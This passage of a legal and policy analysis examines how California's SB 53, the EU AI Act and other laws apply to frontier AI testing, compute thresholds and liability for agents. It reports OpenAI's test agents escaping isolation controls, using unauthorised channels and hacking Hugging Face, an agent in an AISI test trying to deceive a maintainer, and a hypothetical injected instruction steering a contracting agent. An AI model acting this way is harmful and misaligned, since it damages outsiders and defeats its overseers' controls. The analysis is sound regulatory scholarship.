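OpenAI's internal model therefore posed a kind of risk that SB 53 covers but that EU law, because of its exemption, arguably does not. A court might still have to decide whether running a model in a hacking test is "internal use", but it would be odd if that term excluded the most dangerous thing a company does with an unreleased model.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and nobody was hurt in these incidents. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but under the statute that term covers only dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

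Another category in the statute may fit better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking. Its agents used channels that OpenAI had not authorised and got past controls meant to isolate them, so a regulator could argue that this category applies. OpenAI could answer that the agents evaded technical barriers without deceiving anyone.

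EU law has a similar gap. Article 55 of the AI Act requires model providers to report serious incidents, but the Act defines these as incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights. The theft of test answers does not fit easily into any of these categories.

The public cannot find out what OpenAI or Anthropic filed in California. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests and go to the legislature and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first summary is due in 2027. According to the law firm O'Melveny, violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, and the attorney general enforces the law. Hugging Face therefore could not sue under it.

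### The lawsuits so far

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, its complaint led with older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about how carefully it tested. It seeks a court order, the return of profits and $2,500 per violation. Neither the unfair competition claim nor the nuisance claim requires a product to be on the market.

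OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state calls the attack entirely foreseeable, and OpenAI's own account supports this claim, because agents had already broken out of their restrictions in May and June.

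A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's anti-hacking law. It seeks only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, not damages. It argues that it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

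No affected organisation appears to have sued by early December 2026. Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and commit $100 million, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that "neither demand is a lawsuit". Hugging Face is also working with OpenAI on the investigation and has joined its programme for trusted security testers, which may make a suit less attractive. A volunteer maintainer of free software, like the one in AISI's case, would have little money to sue with and, since the code was refused, little loss to claim.

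### The assumption that harm begins with the market

The four assumptions all concern released systems. They rest on a fifth, that a system cannot harm outsiders until it reaches the market or goes into service. This holds for most software. For example, a program that scores CVs can make absurd mistakes in the laboratory without harming any applicant.

It fails for agents because a test can involve real actions. Suppose the software firm tests its recruitment agent on last year's 300 applications before selling it, and somebody leaves the agent connected to the live email account. The agent then sends 295 people rejections for a job that closed a year ago. The firm has not sold the agent, nobody but the firm is using it, and the duties on accuracy and oversight do not yet apply. Data protection law would still cover the applicants' details, but the AI Act would probably add no further protection.

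The central fact of the case is that OpenAI had not released the model, but people still tend to think of AI models as released products. When Pennsylvania joined a group of states demanding answers from the company, the state Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said OpenAI had "released an experimental artificial intelligence model".

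Medicines law has long regulated trials on people before a drug is approved, because the trial itself can injure them. Article 60 of the AI Act similarly regulates planned real-world trials of high-risk systems, which need a plan, generally the consent of participants, and results that people can reverse or disregard. Neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer whom the agent in AISI's test tried to deceive had consented to take part in a test.

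There are good reasons to keep most of the exemption. Testing with safeguards off is how developers and governments learn what a model can do before release, and a heavy compliance burden might lead companies to test less. A narrow change would end the exemption when a test affects anyone outside the organisation running it. Regulators could then demand a report and impose a penalty, but the developer would have no duty to take precautions while it still believed its test was sealed. Preventing further incidents requires a duty that applies before the test starts, such as a duty to check that the environment is closed and to watch the agents while they run. Anthropic and AISI both name these among the precautions they should have taken.

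## Training-compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for systemic-risk models all impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. SB 53 extends to what a laboratory does with its own unreleased models, if their training exceeded that threshold.

### What the three laws count

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties |
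|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 operations | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish a report on each model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of internal risk assessments |
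| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | From January 2027, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, if each chip reached 40 percent of its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. The European threshold is a tenth as high, at 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines also use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

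Europe's AI Act counts compute from all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes. These include pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, as well as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that another model writes for use in training. The one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model is a separate calculation.

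California's definition, according to the California Department of Technology, adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model even though neither step alone would have made it one. If the laboratory instead trains a smaller model from scratch, the count starts again at zero. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the count stays low even when a much larger model wrote the training text.

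### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The idea was attractive because training an advanced model takes a great deal of compute. Compute is also measurable, so developers can estimate it before training starts and auditors can check it afterwards. It is so expensive that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without an exemption.

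The advance estimate matters most for safety because it gives developers notice that a test of the finished model can't. A developer that knows in March that its next model will cross the threshold can have a testing plan ready when training ends in June.

Compute also roughly tracked what models could do. Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its training compute, data and size grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. A regulator could not predict which skill would appear next, but could reasonably expect surprises in the models with the most compute.

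When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. A single compute figure therefore reflected most of what a developer had done to make a model capable. Changes in training and in how people use models have since made that figure a less complete measure.

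### More efficient training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, it takes C ÷ 6^t after t years. The law journal article cites a slower estimate, in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Starting from California's threshold, the two rates give:

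| Time | Compute for the same capability, at 2.5 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A capability that needs 10^26 operations today also drops below the European threshold in about 15 months at the faster rate, or about two and a half years at the slower rate.

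The later rows are the least certain because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A developer with a small budget may therefore get less than the full sixfold gain. But even at the slower rate, within a few years an unchanged threshold no longer covers the capabilities it was meant to cover.

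### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

After pre-training, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model so that it does more of what scored well. This process, called reinforcement learning, can improve a model far more per computing operation than further pre-training can.

The Epoch AI analysis compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The reasoning training probably added less than 10 percent to the compute used in pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. The figures are less uncertain for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during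 reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

The next OpenAI model widened the gap. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly stronger pre-trained base than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

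California and Europe both count reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, but they give every operation the same weight. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then add 10 percent more in reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25. If the model improved as much as GPT-4o did, it would be far more capable than one that used the same total entirely for pre-training, yet SB 53 would not cover it.

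Some compute isn't counted at all. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors write that current rules typically count only the student's training, and that they also leave out the separate models developers build to score attempts during reinforcement learning.

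The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule accounts for capability transferred from one model to another, but to apply it, a regulator needs to know which model the developer distilled.

### Computation while an agent works

An agent also becomes more capable when it has more compute for a task. The usual measure is tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK institute AISI ran the same models with small and large token limits. One test was a simulated network break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

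The institute also estimated the longest hacking task that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The models' training had not changed, so their position relative to any legal threshold had not changed either. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

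Adding this computation to the training total would make almost no difference. A model with 200 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used in each step) needs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so thirty million tokens take about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or about a ten-millionth of California's threshold. To address the effect, a regulator would have to require tests with large budgets or limit how long an agent may run.

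More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by trying attack code to see whether it runs. In AISI's tests, every model stopped improving on a set of health questions within its usual token budget. The recruitment agent would probably gain little from ten times as many tokens, since it can't check whether it picked the right five people. But the compute thresholds exist largely because of dangers such as cyberattacks, where extra tokens help most.

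Tools have a similar effect, as when Claude Code makes a model much better at programming without any further training.

### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish.

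Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even with no limit on its research, 机器之心 reports. Such a developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and synthetic data. The essay is mainly about a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan explains why Anthropic doubts that loss alone would work.

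Public estimates of Claude's training compute had mostly been too high. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov says he had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks the true figure was much lower. This weakens one of the original arguments for compute thresholds. An auditor with access to a developer's records can check the total, but outsiders who study these models closely missed it by a wide margin, so a regulator without that access has to rely on the developer's figure.

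In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected cheaper computing and heavy investment to push more models over the threshold, so that the law might cover too many developers. Both trends are real, but at Anthropic, efficiency gains have kept most new models below the threshold.

### What SB 53 would still require

SB 53 attaches some duties to the developer and others to the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies, is a large frontier developer. The table applies these definitions to four imaginary companies, each with $2 billion in revenue.

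| Training history | Status | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One model at 3 × 10^26, five at 6 × 10^25 | Large frontier developer | All duties for the largest model; no model reports for the other five |
| Six models at 6 × 10^25, nothing larger begun | Not a frontier developer | None |
| Six models at 6 × 10^25, and a run just begun that should reach 2 × 10^26 | Large frontier developer | Safety framework and staff protections now; a model report when it releases the new model |
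| One model at 7 × 10^25, later extended with 4 × 10^25 | Large frontier developer | All duties for the extended version |

Anthropic most likely resembles the first company. The word "most" allows for some larger models, and Nesov guesses that the biggest, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. Anthropic also acted as a covered developer when it published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025. It must therefore keep its safety framework up to date, protect employees who report dangers, and avoid misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

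None of this brings the smaller models fully under the law. The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, and the duty to report critical safety incidents also concerns frontier models. The public report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. If Nesov is right that the Opus 4.5 to 4.8 models used less than 10^26 operations, Opus 4.7, which reached a real company's database during Anthropic's tests, falls outside all three duties.

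The second company in the table is the one Kaplan has in mind, a developer at the frontier with no training run above the threshold. SB 53 would impose no duties on it, however large its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that meet the compute test.

Legislators created this gap on purpose. An earlier version of the bill also covered foundation models below the compute threshold, but the sponsors dropped them in response to opposition, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). In the same round of changes, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. At the time, the excluded models were mostly weaker than those still covered.

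When a model falls below the threshold, the public mainly loses information. Another California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as requiring developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Companies often publish such assessments voluntarily, as Anthropic does for its main models, but a company that does so voluntarily can stop, or leave out an awkward result, without breaking this law.

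The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so EU rules would still cover most of these models, including one trained with 6 × 10^25. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the US threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 as well. At a sixfold yearly gain, that change would keep models covered for about 15 months longer.

### A filter that can be moved

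Supporters of thresholds do not claim that compute measures danger exactly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a filter to select models for closer examination, and including a way to update the threshold. Epoch AI and its co-authors agree that the developers that spend the most on compute will probably keep producing the most capable models. A narrow test also spares other developers, which Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* counts in SB 53's favour, provided that the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

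A compute threshold's false alarms are easier to correct than its misses. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue to the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, which takes some time and legal fees. Nobody takes a second look at a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold will miss more dangerous models unless it is updated.

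In the EU, the Commission can also designate such models individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The annex that guides these decisions lists autonomy, tool use and benchmark results among its criteria. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a large effect on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the Commission can designate only models it knows about and can examine, and its evaluation unit is small.

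The European Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

California's regulators have no comparable powers. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust its scope by regulation, but the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. Only the legislature can change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, six months before anyone outside Anthropic knew how little compute most Claude models had used.

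If the California legislature acts on the report during 2027, an ordinary statute would take effect in January 2028. By then, at a sixfold yearly gain, about 1.4 × 10^25 operations would achieve what took 10^26 in December 2026. The legislature would have to set a new threshold for 2028 and later, or delegate the power to change it.

The department also has to decide what the threshold is for. It must keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and that frontier moves. If the leading developers begin using 10^27 operations, that wording could justify raising the threshold. But the scale of harm that SB 53 calls catastrophic is fixed, and the compute needed to build a model that could cause it keeps falling. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier,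 may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation, but the legislature did not foresee models at the frontier that fall below the threshold.

The criteria for the report support keeping compute in some form. The department must prefer definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third after Anthropic's disclosure.

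### Export limits on computers

The United States has used a numerical limit on computing before. During the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed to some countries. From 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary machines soon became that fast, and successive presidents raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, about 27 times the 1996 figure.

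Even with a higher limit, a buyer could link many permitted machines to get the power of a forbidden one. The General Accounting Office, the federal audit agency, told Congress in 2000 that the system had become ineffective. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point operations and gives extra weight to the vector processors common in specialised supercomputers. The department has raised the limit under the new measure several times too.

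This history partly supports the defenders of AI thresholds. A threshold can stay useful for years if officials can update it, and they can replace the measure when changing the number is no longer enough. But the export limits were easier to update, because faster computers made them too strict and exporters welcomed each increase. AI thresholds become too lax as algorithms improve, and lowering them adds duties for companies used to having none. The opposition that got smaller models removed from SB 53 would probably return.

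Recent export controls on AI chips show how companies can game a technical threshold. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold the A800 in China, a version of an existing chip with connections slow enough to fall under the limit. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and rewrote the rule around processing power. AI developers have cut training compute mainly to save money, not because of the law. If the 10^26 threshold came to matter more, they would have another reason to stop training a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

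### Triggers other than compute

A regulator could test what the finished model can do. This is the most direct test, and it would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. It would also be harder to game than a test of pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no downside, whereas understating a model's general capability means selling a worse product or lying. But a capability test gives no warning before training, and its result depends on how many tokens the tester allows. Suppose a law covered any model that could complete a five-hour hacking task. On AISI's estimates, the leading models would be exempt at 2.5 million tokens and covered at 50 million. The law would have to set the token limit and raise it as tokens became cheaper.

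*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53 passed, proposed considering a mixture of factors, including a model's capabilities, its level of access, where people deploy it, and how it behaves when testers attack it. According to a summary of the report by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, static thresholds can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones. The mixture would describe danger much better than a single number, but a company could not easily work out for itself whether the law applied.

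Triggers based on the developer avoid that problem. The law would cover a company because of its size or its spending on AI, and would then apply to all of its advanced models, including those it never releases. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on research and development as a possible test. The approach fits what Anthropic disclosed. The experiments that make training efficient still require compute, so a company at the frontier spends heavily even if no single run is large.

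New York's June 2025 bill defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models, before later amendments introduced the revenue test. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, used more measures of scale, including a market value above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute of 10^26 operations. A company would also need a system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

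Revenue alone would be a poor test. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would not be covered, while a supermarket chain that trained a small model to forecast demand could be. Spending on AI research is a better test, though accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as research. The simplest repair to SB 53 would be to make heavy AI spending an alternative to the compute test, so that a developer meeting either test had to comply with the law for all its advanced models. Compute would still serve as an early signal for companies whose overall AI spending is not yet that high.

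California may extend some duties to all AI companies, regardless of training compute. In November 2026 the state recommended mandatory baseline standards for all of them, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopts the recommendations, the compute threshold would determine only which companies face additional duties. Small developers, which the threshold was meant to protect, would bear compliance costs.

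In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still faces in implementing SB 53. Even a spending threshold would leave out some dangerous cases. Ten people could take an open-weight model, train it further for hacking with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, and run it with up to 50 million tokens a task. Their company and their training run would both be too small to meet the thresholds, so a regulator would have to learn of the model some other way before it could test it.

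## Rules that hold the user of an agent to its acts

The ten people with an open-weight model and a large token budget fall below every compute threshold. But if their agent orders $40,000 of cloud computing in the company's name, the company owes the money under existing American law, regardless of the model's size or how much the agent decided for itself.

The rule that holds users to their agents' acts comes from a 1999 contract statute. California applied a similar idea to lawsuits over harm in January 2026, and British regulators apply one to businesses whose agents deal with customers. None of these rules assumes that a person is watching the software.

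### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. It comes from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft laws for all of them. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that starts actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. This definition covers both a ticket website and the recruitment agent.

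Section 14 lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what the agents did or the terms they reached. Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an acceptance, to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' commentary counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's acts. Ordinary contract law determines the content of the contract.

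Suppose the recruitment agency charges 15 percent of a new manager's first-year pay, and the employer's agent accepts those terms. If the employer hires one of the five candidates at $60,000, it owes $9,000. It can't refuse to pay on the ground that nobody on its staff read the terms. It can still raise any objection it could have raised if a person had accepted them, for instance that the fee was illegal.

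The employer would probably owe the full fee even if the HR officer had told the agent to accept no more than 10 percent, because the agency could not have known about the limit and only the employer could have built it into the agent's permissions. The result would change if the agency had hidden an instruction in its message telling the agent to accept 40 percent, since a company can't claim to have relied on an acceptance it engineered. If an outsider planted the instruction, both companies are innocent, and the Act doesn't clearly settle which of them bears the loss.

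Section 10 covers errors in messages between the parties. If two companies agree on a checking procedure, such as reading back each order, and only one follows it, that company can escape an error that the other would have caught by following it too. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's agent can also withdraw if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from what was received. A contract can't remove this protection.

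But section 10 protects people who make mistakes, and here the agent may make the mistake instead. Say the employer's agent books 50 candidate assessments at $200 each when the HR officer wanted five. The general law of mistake then applies, and the employer can usually avoid the $10,000 bill only if the agency caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

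Establishing what a company had reason to know is hard when software handled both sides of a deal. Singapore's highest court faced this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the program's author had known and believed when writing it, and let the trades stand. A language-model agent has no author who chose its prices in advance, so a court using that method would have much less to examine. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 has a more usable rule. A company can't rely on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the company knew or should have known this. For example, an agency that normally sells this employer five assessments should have questioned an order for 50.

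The uniform text of section 14 has not changed since 1999, although a few states have added to their own versions, as Arizona did for blockchain records in 2017. In their commentary, the drafters considered programs that might one day learn from experience, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for them. The Act has lasted mainly because it defines an agent by what it does for a party, and because it requires no human step that would become impractical as software got faster.

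The 1999 Act also addresses an easier problem than the EU AI Act does. Under it, both parties have agreed to deal electronically, the loss is usually money, and contract law fills any gaps in the statute. The applicant whom the job board's filter removed has no contract with the employer, so the 1999 Act doesn't help them.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about a fare refund. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

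California's AB 316 now rules out that kind of defence by statute. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It therefore covers more companies than the 1999 Act does, including the AI laboratory and the software firms in the recruitment example.

Courts can reach similar results without such a statute. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. AB 316 would not have barred Google's argument, which concerned the care users should take rather than the software's independence.

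AB 316 creates no new right to sue. A plaintiff must still show that the defendant broke some other law, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the rejected applicant sued the employer, the agency and the job board in California, each could present evidence that the others were at fault.

| What a company might argue | Still open after AB 316? |
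|---|---|
| Our agent chose the filter by itself | No |
| The agency's request led to the filter | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |
| Nobody could have predicted that "reliable" would become "continuously employed" | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The applicant had only a 1.5 percent chance of an interview anyway | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| The job really does require continuous experience | Yes, as a justification |

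The third argument is close to the first. A lawyer who can't tell the jury that the agent acted autonomously can still say that its choice was unforeseeable, and may call the same engineer to prove it. In a negligence case, where the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care, AB 316 could therefore change the wording of the defence more than its substance. The courts will have to decide how to separate the two arguments.

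Discrimination law leaves less room for this. An employer can be liable for a selection practice that screens out a protected group, even if nobody intended or predicted the effect, unless the employer can justify the practice. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, compared with the six months the EU AI Act requires for deployers' logs.

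A case against Workday, a maker of HR software, suggests that the company behind a screening tool can be liable as well. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's tools rejected more than 100 of his applications, alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. A federal court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of those employers, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. The employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which their own staff used to do.

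The ruling decided only that the case could go ahead. If the theory holds, the job board is the most exposed company in the recruitment example, because it made the rejections. But it would be harder to show that the board was acting on the employer's behalf, because the employer may never have heard of it, whereas Workday's customers chose Workday.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the July break-in, AB 316 would also bar OpenAI from arguing that its agents had attacked the company on their own initiative. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, though California already disputes this in its own suit.

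### British regulators and the comparison with employees

Britain has reached much the same position without new legislation. On 9 March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

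The comparison with employees slightly understates businesses' liability for their agents. An employer in Britain is generally liable for an employee's wrongs only if they are closely connected with the job, so it may escape liability for a waiter who assaults a stranger on a day off. The CMA makes no such exception for an agent that goes beyond its task. It advises businesses to test their agents, have experienced staff review what the agents do and fix faults quickly. This makes a breach less likely, but the business is still responsible if one happens.

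On 30 October four regulators that work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The four are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as explaining how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these agents. The regulators thus do not treat an agent's autonomy as a reason to suspend the ordinary rules.

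In the recruitment example, the British position is clear in principle but incomplete in detail. The CMA's guidance concerns customers, and an applicant is not the employer's customer. But the applicant may be a consumer of the job board's service. If the board promises to show profiles to suitable employers but hides profiles with career gaps without telling anyone, it may be misleading its users, and under the guidance it could not blame the agent.

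The applicant's claim against the employer would rest mainly on the Equality Act 2010. Under section 109, a company is liable for discrimination by its agents, in the older legal sense, when they act with its authority, even if it did not know what they were doing. The employer might therefore be liable for the agency's discrimination. It is much less certain that the employer would also be liable for the job board, which the agency's software found. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is not one of the forum's four regulators, enforces the Act. The Information Commission could still examine how the companies used the applicant's data.

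*The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) points out that a single retail assistant could raise concerns for all four DRCF regulators at once. A company that checks only its consumer law duties may therefore miss several others.

### When the user is a private person

Holding users responsible is fair when they are businesses that chose the software and can test it, but harsher on someone who installs a personal agent to organise family shopping. On 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, the CMA (2026) put most of the responsibility on the supplier. It argued that suppliers will always know more than their customers about how an agent works and where it fails, so they must understand the risks and act on them.

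The supplier must also explain what each level of access means, let people change it easily, and avoid surprising terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the CMA, which is still reviewing how Muse works in practice.

Suppliers may have additional duties if their agents handle money. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, make payments easier or take investment decisions for consumers. Such regulation has an advantage over a lawsuit because it can apply before anyone loses money.

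Regulators depend on companies approaching them early, and not all companies do. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that the four regulators complained in an open letter to ministers on 16 November that firms' engagement had been uneven. Loosemore's own objection is that the government has no published position on agents that use public services for citizens. Someone whose agent fills in a benefits form wrongly may lose income they need to live on, and rules written for shopping may not give them a remedy.

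### Three users and three correct contracts

A rule that binds each user to its own agent's acts treats a chain of agents as a series of separate dealings between two parties. The employer has a contract with the agency, and the agency has one with the job board. The agency and the job board each delivered what their client's agent had asked for, but together they excluded the applicant.

Liability law can combine several companies' contributions to a loss, but how it divides the payment matters when one of them has no money. Suppose a court puts the applicant's loss at $40,000 and assigns 60 percent of the blame to the job board, 30 percent to the agency and 10 percent to the employer. If the job board is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share, the applicant receives $16,000. If the companies are jointly liable, the applicant can collect the full $40,000 from the other two. In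 injury cases, California uses joint liability for economic losses such as lost wages and separate shares for pain and suffering, and AB 316 does not change this.

### A user who cannot pay

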